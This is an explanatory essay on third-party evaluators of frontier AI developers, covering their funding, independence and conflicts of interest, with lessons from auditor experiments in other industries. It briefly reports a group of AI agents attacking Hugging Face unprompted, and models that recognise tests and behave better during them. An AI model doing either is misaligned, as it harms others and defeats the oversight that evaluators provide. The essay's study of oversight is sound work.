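# Outside examiners of AI development: how they work and whether they are impartial

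## Who examines AI companies from outside, and what impartiality means

In an outside examination of an AI company, people who do not work for the company test its models, read its internal records or check its claims about risk. Outside examiners mainly study frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An examiner may be a nonprofit with a few dozen staff, a consulting firm or a government institute. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law in autumn 2026 required developers to admit outside examiners, so almost every examination of an unreleased model has depended on a voluntary agreement with the developer.

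### Why anyone wants outsiders

A developer knows far more about its models than anyone else. It holds the training data, the unreleased versions, the logs of what the models did when employees used them, and the record of what went wrong. It also benefits when its models are judged safe, because a finding of serious danger can delay a product. Developers publish risk reports, in which they argue how dangerous their models are and why their safeguards suffice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, conceded the weakness of these reports in a September 2026 essay. He wrote that Anthropic's reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) calls this the most telling line in the essay.

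Publishing more would not fully solve this problem. Developers have good reason to keep some safety evidence confidential, such as security arrangements or training methods, and much of the evidence means little to non-experts. An outside examiner can study such material under a promise of confidentiality and tell the public what it shows. Outsiders may also have skills that the developer lacks. A biosecurity group, for example, may think of ways to test a model that its developers would not.

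Developers have their own reasons for wanting examiners. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to the company's safety claims, guard against blind spots and foster trust. The wish for trust could lead a developer to choose either a strict examiner or a lenient one, since both can foster it, at least until something goes wrong.

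### Kinds of review

An internal review is done by the developer's own employees, who know the systems well but answer to the managers whose decisions they are judging. A hired contractor comes from outside but serves the developer's purposes, on a task the developer sets and usually pays for. An independent third party chooses its own questions and is responsible for reporting its findings to someone other than the developer, most often the public.

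Actual engagements often fall between these. Goodfire, which builds tools for reading the internal workings of AI models, agreed in November 2026 to analyse OpenAI's models during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, which puts Goodfire close to a contractor. The research lab Transluce reached a different agreement with OpenAI in the same month. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab takes no payment and keeps editorial control of its report, while OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access.

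An evaluation is a test of a model, or an assessment of the risk it poses, usually without a fixed pass mark. The evaluator typically gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses to learn what it can do or whether it misbehaves. An audit checks a company's claims or conduct against stated criteria, as an accountant checks a balance sheet against accounting rules. Few examinations of AI companies are audits in this sense yet, because the field has hardly any agreed criteria, though politicians and journalists use the word "auditor" loosely.

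In a risk report review, the examiner judges whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions. In an incident investigation, the examiner tries to establish what happened, why, and whether it could happen again. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's, but has a different employer. The other forms of examination each cover one model, document or event, while an embedded evaluator is supposed to stay long enough to see how the company behaves from week to week.

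### The main examiners

The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

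The list of evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* gives a fair idea of how much outside testing depends on developers' consent. It has fifteen entries, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and METR marks twelve of them as partnerships. The other three, which METR carried out with no company involvement, were of models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. An evaluator can test such models whenever it likes, but it needs the developer to give it access to test a closed model before release.

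Several other nonprofits work beside METR:

- Redwood Research studies how humans might lose control of AI systems. One of its employees joined a METR employee for a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which METR published in October 2026.
- SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, and examined OpenAI's Astra model before its release.
- Transluce, a registered US charity, studies model behaviour and builds tools for other researchers. Its pilot at OpenAI runs for six weeks from early December 2026.

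Apollo Research looks for models that work covertly against their developers' intentions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it announced that six of its people would spend four months inside OpenAI. It also offers a monitoring product, Watcher, so examining developers is not its only line of business.

Irregular, a security company called Pattern Labs until 2025, tests how useful models are for cyberattacks. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, OpenAI listed its outside testers as Pattern Labs, METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, became the first embedded evaluator when Anthropic announced the partnership in September 2026. Anthropic pays for that work directly, CNBC reported, and Accenture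 has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools.

The two government examiners are the UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes" and took their present names in 2025. Their agreements with developers are voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, under one such agreement, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf online, and found two previously unknown security flaws in it.

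The field is small. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR, one of the most prominent, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. People who understand frontier models well enough to examine them have often worked at a frontier developer or live and work among its staff. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its assessments had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

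### Independence and impartiality

Independence means freedom from ties that could sway an examiner, such as money, ownership, a career or the need for continued access. Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact, where no such tie affects the examiner's work, from independence in appearance, where an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect that one does. Impartiality means reaching the verdict that the evidence supports, whomever it favours. Independence makes impartiality more likely and easier to believe, but does not prove it, because an examiner with no ties can still be careless or have made up its mind about the company beforehand.

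METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how an examiner can have some of these properties without the others. METR (2026) opened its post on the model with a notice that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR took no payment, but it relied on OpenAI for access and for permission to publish, and readers have reason to wonder whether the communications team's approval affected the safety evaluation. If OpenAI changed nothing, METR held nothing back to please it, and every figure followed from the tests, then METR was impartial and independent in fact, but not independent in appearance. A reader of the post cannot tell whether this is what happened or whether OpenAI softened a paragraph.

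METR has described facing a pressure milder than censorship. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it disclosed that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It had also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, which are removals of information from a report before publication at the developer's demand. METR stood by its conclusions, and each choice is reasonable on its own, but all of them favour the companies. METR was not obliged to disclose these choices, and examiners that disclose less may have made just as many.

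Two other threats to impartiality can arise without any pressure from the developer. Self-review occurs when examiners judge work that they helped to design or improve. CAISI helped OpenAI to repair ChatGPT Agent, so it would have been judging its own work if it had then certified the product as secure. Capture occurs when an examiner gradually shifts towards the outlook or interests of those it examines, which can happen even when the people involved remain honest.

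### From ARC Evals to the September pledges

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations and partly, she told TIME, because she expected to be more effective as a critic from outside. She founded ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, and the group evaluated GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. It became a separate nonprofit called METR that December.

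For the next two years METR's published work with developers consisted mostly of tests of particular models. In October 2025 it turned to the developers' own reasoning. METR's *Updates* lists its first review of a risk report on 28 October, an assessment of a pilot report by Anthropic on the danger of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Further reviews of Anthropic's reports followed in March, May, October and November 2026. By June 2026 Amodei was calling for laws requiring testing by qualified third parties and, as The Decoder reported, for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models.

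In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being asked. Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe incidents of its own. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit to investigate, and they published their findings in late August after six days on site.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He argued this because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do with greater powers. He proposed three steps. In the first, which Anthropic committed to immediately and on its own, the company would give a team of embedded third-party evaluators "ongoing, employee-like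 access". The second was coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination among governments.

Amodei proposed that these evaluators verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) of training processes as well as finished models. He named METR as a suitable evaluator and compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison is imperfect because bank supervisors act for the state, whereas Anthropic would invite its evaluators. The first step also supports the other two. If companies promise one another to go slower, somebody has to be able to check that they do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim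 that embedded evaluators could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts".

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied the same day, calling independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and adding "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote only "Dario is right", without committing his company to anything. On 29 September, executives of six large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

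In October, soon after making its matching pledge, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Transluce said that its own access was not comparable to an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four projects but pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the first duty on Amodei's list.

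Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by 30 November, when Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should require them. In December, thezvi judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company was yet giving the full access it had promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

Many of the doubters want outside examination to succeed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether auditors that publish unfavourable reports will lose business. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder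 of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of OpenAI's assessors is allowed to read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was the harshest, arguing that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated has the final say over much of it. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Other critics are more concerned about the tests than about who runs them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that it is very hard to make results hold outside the settings in which evaluators obtained them, and some researchers fear that models increasingly recognise when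 they are being tested and behave better during the test.

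## Who chooses and pays the examiners

In nearly every examination of an unreleased model so far, the developer has chosen the examiner. A law that requires examinations does not necessarily change this. Illinois passed one in July 2026 that, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission their own independent audits starting in 2028.

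Letting a developer choose its examiner can bias a review even if every examiner is honest. Suppose three evaluators look at the same evidence and, in good faith, put the chance of a serious incident at 1, 3 and 10 per cent. A developer that knows their earlier work can guess which will be the most reassuring and invite only that one. The public then sees only the 1 per cent estimate. Experts have raised concerns about Anthropic's and OpenAI's power to choose their examiners, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

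### Fees and other business

Examiners have a reason to please whoever pays them. An examiner who reports a serious danger may lose the next contract, and one who fears this may interpret ambiguous evidence in the payer's favor without meaning to. In experiments in other industries, auditors reported differently when researchers changed who paid them.

Anthropic accepted this risk when it hired Accenture's Faculty. Faculty's staff will try to provoke Anthropic's models into misbehaving, assess their alignment and test the safeguards around them. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators while Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding its capacity for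 this work. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic defended paying Faculty directly by citing the task's urgency, but said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources".

The two companies were already in business together. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice within Accenture that helps other companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would train on Claude and that the companies would together fund a centre inside Accenture to design new products. The two companies planned to start with customers in heavily regulated fields such as banking, healthcare and government.

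This business probably gives Accenture a stronger reason for leniency than the fee does. If Faculty reported that Claude was too unreliable for a bank, Faculty would damage a product that thousands of its colleagues are paid to install in banks. Accenture also has a reputation to protect, and it does not depend on Anthropic alone. It had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The OpenAI deal makes Anthropic's business less important to Accenture, but it also gives Accenture another reason to want the public to trust frontier models in general.

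On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced the Faculty partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, and an evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings. They also wrote that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the developers.

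These conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator if the payment does not depend on the findings, so Anthropic's fee to Faculty could satisfy the letter. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the joint business group is much harder to reconcile with it. When NPR asked both companies for comment, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that did not mention the potential conflict.

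Some examiners want to charge fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. Without fees, the field can grow only as large as donors allow, and it has to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Financial auditors routinely charge their clients. But AI developers can replace examiners at will, and a fee does more harm when the client can easily replace an examiner whose findings it dislikes.

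### METR's money

METR can work without fees because it receives donations from wealthy individuals, the UK AI Security Institute, the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED), and foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI.

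In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. CNBC found in METR's tax filing that it received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Even so, METR can pay its small staff for a long time without a developer's money, so no developer could threaten it with bankruptcy by withholding a fee.

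Donations can also sway an examiner, who may not want to disappoint a donor with money or friends in the company under review. METR therefore cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Rich people often give through charitable funds that they advise, and the payment is then in the fund's name. Without the words "at the direction of", an Anthropic employee could donate to METR this way without breaking the rule.

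As METR words it, the ban does not cover people who invest in developers without working for them. METR's supporters include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A donor who profits when Anthropic does well might prefer lenient reviews of the company. This is a reason to check METR's verdicts on Anthropic closely, though it does not show that any of them was wrong.

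The free model access that METR receives is also worth money. Developers charge for their models by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word, and an agent working on a long task can use millions of tokens. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied access and tokens for METR's evaluations, research and engineering, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR has disclosed that this free use, together with its work on nonpublic models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

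METR depends on developers' goodwill far more for access to unreleased models than for free tokens. With $71 million in commitments, the charity could buy at least some of the tokens it needs for models already on sale, but it cannot buy access to a model that the developer has not released. A rule could make free access an obligation instead of a favour. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Evaluators who receive free access under such a code have less reason to feel grateful for it.

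METR also recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in each company assessment. METR told NPR that it weighs "required skills and potential bias", so a tie to a developer does not automatically exclude someone from an assessment. A strict ban would be easier for outsiders to trust, but it could leave METR without the only person able to do a particular job. Readers learn from a disclosure that a conflict exists, but not how much it affected the result. Evaluators who adopt AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation, also answer questions about their conflicts.

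### Who pays for the tests

Developers sometimes pay outsiders to build tests rather than run them. Anthropic, for example, set up a $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. Grantees also receive access to models and technical support, and they build evaluations that any developer can use. Anthropic promises that they will work fully independently. Still, a group that hopes for a second grant has some reason to avoid designing a test on which Claude does badly. This would be hard to detect, because there would be no results to compare if nobody built the test.

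The best-known dispute over such funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, released it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

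In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI researchers, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had funded the work and could see most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He conceded that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to tell the contributors. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems.

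A developer that has seen the answers could train its model on them, or choose the version of the model that scores best. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either. But mathematicians who objected to helping OpenAI had no chance to refuse, and readers who took o3's score as an independent measurement did not know that OpenAI had paid for the test and could read most of it.

Epoch published an account of who owned the problems and who could see them, and prepared a separate group of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 itself and reported a score of about 10 per cent. This did not prove OpenAI's figure false, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with more computing power, and the set of problems was different. Still, Epoch had published a far lower score than the one OpenAI, its funder,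 had announced. That counts in favour of Epoch's impartiality, even though the secrecy had made it look less independent.

### Shares, jobs and friends

An examiner who owns shares in a developer loses money if an unfavourable report lowers the company's value. In October 2026 Anthropic published criteria that bar evaluators from having a stake in the company or depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It is unclear how Faculty, which Anthropic pays, meets the condition on dependence, though Accenture, which Faculty is part of, is far too large to depend on a single client. A rule for organisations may also not cover shares held by their staff, since people who leave a developer often keep shares they earned there.

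A developer can also buy part of a company that tests AI models. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, which sold training data to many of Meta's competitors and ranked their models on private tests. Many customers then stepped back from Scale, according to Sacra's *Neutral Human Evaluation for AI Safety*, which is based on an interview with an executive at Prolific. Prolific competes with Scale and gains from this argument, but the reason given is plausible. Customers give such a supplier their prompts, their models' failures and hints of their plans, and no developer wants a rival to own a company that holds this information. An evaluator partly owned by one developer might go easy on its owner, and other developers might stop giving it access.

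Past employment is harder to avoid in such a small field. Miles Brundage, like METR's founder, came from OpenAI. He led policy research there before founding AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. A former employee may feel loyalty to old colleagues, or may have left in anger and be looking for faults. But former employees also make better examiners in other ways, because they know which records exist and which questions the developer's staff would prefer not to answer.

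The prospect of a future job may sway an examiner more, since the job could depend on what the report says. Two of the OpenAI employees dismissed in October 2026 had previously worked for examiners, Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to seem reasonable and easy to work with. But both men blamed their dismissal on their communication with outside evaluators, so people who make this move may also help their former colleagues learn what is happening inside the developer.

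Friendships can have a similar effect even when the examiner has no hope of gain, because few people enjoy publishing something that will hurt a friend's work. The close relationships that METR has disclosed are one example. The charities that pay for examinations can have such connections too. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended grants of about $1.5 million to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive.

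The usual remedy is recusal, in which anyone with a close tie to the company steps aside from the review. A large accounting firm can easily find a replacement, but this is harder in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that examiners need expertise and that this will "probably mean that their paths, their careers have crossed". If people throughout a field have friends in the industry, a second opinion from within that field is a weaker check than it appears to be.

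### Why an unpaid examiner can still depend on the developer

An evaluator that takes no money still needs developers to give it access. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR acknowledged that companies had given it nonpublic access and computing credits without the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought outside evaluators should have. Whether METR took on a larger auditing role would depend partly on how keen developers were to work with it.

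METR's reputation rests largely on reports that it could not have written without access that developers grant. If a developer stopped inviting it, METR would keep its donors for a while, but it would have less to tell them, and another evaluator would do the next review. METR can work this out without any threat from the developer. Its staff may also sincerely believe that a mild report this year is worth the chance to look more closely next year, and they could find the same argument persuasive every year.

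In October 2026, METR obtained firmer terms from Anthropic. Six METR employees received access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic gave up any right to veto their findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Giving up the veto removed Anthropic's most direct way to punish an unwelcome finding, but Anthropic had still selected METR, and no law obliged it to invite METR back.

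SecureBio is in a weaker position. It has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, so it needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication once the review was finished. Starting with limited trust is sensible, because an outsider who leaks details about biological weapons could do great harm. But SecureBio is reviewing a company that is also evaluating it, and it knows that its prospects may depend on how Anthropic feels about the result.

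Rules meant to protect trade secrets could deepen this dependence. Reuters reported that the developers and evaluators have discussed barring a team embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make it harder for an evaluator to carry secrets to a competitor, but the evaluator would have only one developer to work with and more to lose by displeasing it.

However, a developer that drops an examiner risks bad publicity. Because Amodei has publicly endorsed METR, journalists would ask why if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report. METR also works with several competing developers and could study openly downloadable models if a developer cut off its access. An obscure examiner has much less protection, since its departure might go unnoticed.

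### Other ways to pay

Examiners funded by philanthropy, as METR is, don't depend on the companies they review for income. The main weakness of this arrangement is that donors choose what to fund. Someone who gives to a group studying how people could lose control of AI probably already believes the danger is serious, so the group might lean towards alarm to keep its donors, just as a paid contractor might lean towards reassurance to keep its client. Donors can also lose interest suddenly, and large donors with no stake in the industry become harder to find as AI companies make more people rich.

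Private investors also fund evaluators. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models perform in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Investors can pay for faster growth than most charities can, but they expect a return, which the evaluator has to earn from customers. If those customers are AI developers, the evaluator again depends on fees from the companies it examines. If they are businesses deciding which model to buy, the evaluator has a better reason to be accurate, but it will probably test for what those businesses worry about, which may not include catastrophe.

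A pooled levy would collect money from all frontier developers, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and a separate body would use it to pay examiners. No examiner would then be paid directly by the company it was reviewing. The separate body would also have to assign the examiners, because if each developer still picked its own, a strict examiner could lose work just as it can now. A company could leave a voluntary pool after a bad report, so the levy would probably have to be required by law. Even then, the examiners' total income would depend on the industry's success, and developers would have a strong incentive to influence the body that spends the money.

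Government funding can free an examiner from depending on the industry's goodwill, especially if a legislature also grants the power to demand access. But the government must then resist the temptation to help its national companies win a race against foreign ones, or to cut an examiner's budget after an embarrassing finding. Politics can also prevent a publicly funded examiner from getting models that a developer is willing to share. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on sending American models to the UK AI Security Institute for early safety testing, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

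A government can also license private examiners. Andrew Freedman, whose group Fathom has promoted this approach, told CNBC that without government oversight, examiners that rely on the large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would let the state exclude an examiner that approved everything, but it alone would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed examiner.

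## What experiments on auditors in other industries show

Examiners of AI companies have many reasons to be lenient, but this does not prove that any of them have been. In other industries, researchers have measured how auditors respond to similar pressures. In the best of these studies, researchers compared the auditors' reports with their own measurements of the same things to see how inaccurate the reports were.

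### When shading a report pays

Suppose an examiner has found a serious problem and is tempted to shade the report, which means making it more favourable than the evidence allows. An honest report might cost the examiner its relationship with the company. Let V be the value of that relationship, and d the rise in the chance of losing it after an adverse report. Shading then saves the examiner d × V on average. But someone may expose the false report later. Let q be the chance of this, and L the loss that would follow, for instance in reputation or lawsuits. An examiner who cares only about these amounts will shade the report when

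d × V > q × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the relationship is worth $2 million and an adverse report raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. Shading the report then saves the examiner $1 million on average. If exposure would cost the examiner $10 million, a 5 per cent chance of exposure means an expected loss of $500,000, which is less than the saving. At 15 per cent, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so the examiner does better by reporting honestly. The expected loss equals the saving at 10 per cent, and below that even a penalty five times the value of the relationship does not deter a purely selfish examiner.

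Many examiners would report honestly even when they would gain by shading their findings, so the model does not predict what any particular examiner will do. It is useful for sorting reforms into four kinds: making the examiner harder to dismiss (a lower d), reducing what the relationship is worth (a lower V), checking more reports (a higher q) and punishing false ones more heavily (a higher L).

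### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. For the factories in the later trial, the auditor was a private firm. It visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent its report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

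Under the rules, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. At such prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them. Because nobody checked the reports, q in the model was close to zero, even though L was large on paper.

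Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a reform. Their two-year trial began in 2009 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to new rules, while the rest, the control group, went on hiring and paying auditors as before.

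The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
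- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked some control plants so they could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. In the control group, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. False reporting was worse for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. Auditors reported 93 per cent of control plants as within the limit, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors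 had reported. Auditors who wanted only to protect dirty plants had no reason to make clean ones look worse, so some were probably writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some false reporting continued, since 39 per cent of their particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

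Some firms, 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. The people and their training were the same at both groups of plants, so the terms of the work must have made much of the difference, rather than only attracting more honest firms. A direct comparison of these firms' reports with back-checks also favored the new rules, but the result was less certain because there were far fewer readings to compare.

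About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far readings typically fall from their average). A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

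Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator punished them hardest. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases when the reading was less than 50 per cent above the limit, so those plants had little to fear from an honest auditor.

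### Which change made auditors honest

Each of the four changes corresponds to a term in the model. Random assignment lowered d, because a plant could no longer replace an auditor whose findings it disliked. It also meant that a reputation for leniency no longer helped an auditor get work, at least among the plants in the scheme. Paying auditors from a central pool further weakened the link between findings and income, because the plant did not pay the fee and so could not withhold it.

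Back-checks raised q. Pay for accuracy raised L, since an auditor caught with bad figures could lose up to 17,500 rupees per audit. The generous flat fee may also have raised L, because an auditor expelled from the scheme would lose better-paid work. The fee also removed a temptation the model leaves out, to save money by inventing readings instead of taking them.

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the plants under the new rules got all the changes at once. There were too few plants to separately test every change, such as back-checks or central payment.

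The parts also depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers if there were no back-checks. Without random assignment, plants would still look for lenient auditors, even if a central pool paid the fees. Duflo and colleagues doubted that central payment would work alone, and the same concern applies to a pooled levy on AI developers that lets them choose their examiners.

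Two results hint at the separate effects. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at plants under the new rules but did not jump at control plants. However, all the auditors in the scheme moved to the new pay at the same time, so something else that changed between the two years could have contributed. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also reported more accurately at control plants, perhaps because they now thought they might be checked there too. The researchers treat this second result as tentative.

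### Moral seduction

The model assumes that an examiner who slants a report knows it is false. But in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that most auditors who go wrong don't notice the pressures that gradually bias their judgment. They call this process moral seduction. They were writing after a series of American accounting scandals, the best known of which destroyed the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

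They imagine an auditor who is drawn into fraud over four years without ever facing a single large choice between honesty and fraud. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and the auditor overlooks it, partly because an objection would raise questions about the earlier approval. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are both hiding what they have done.

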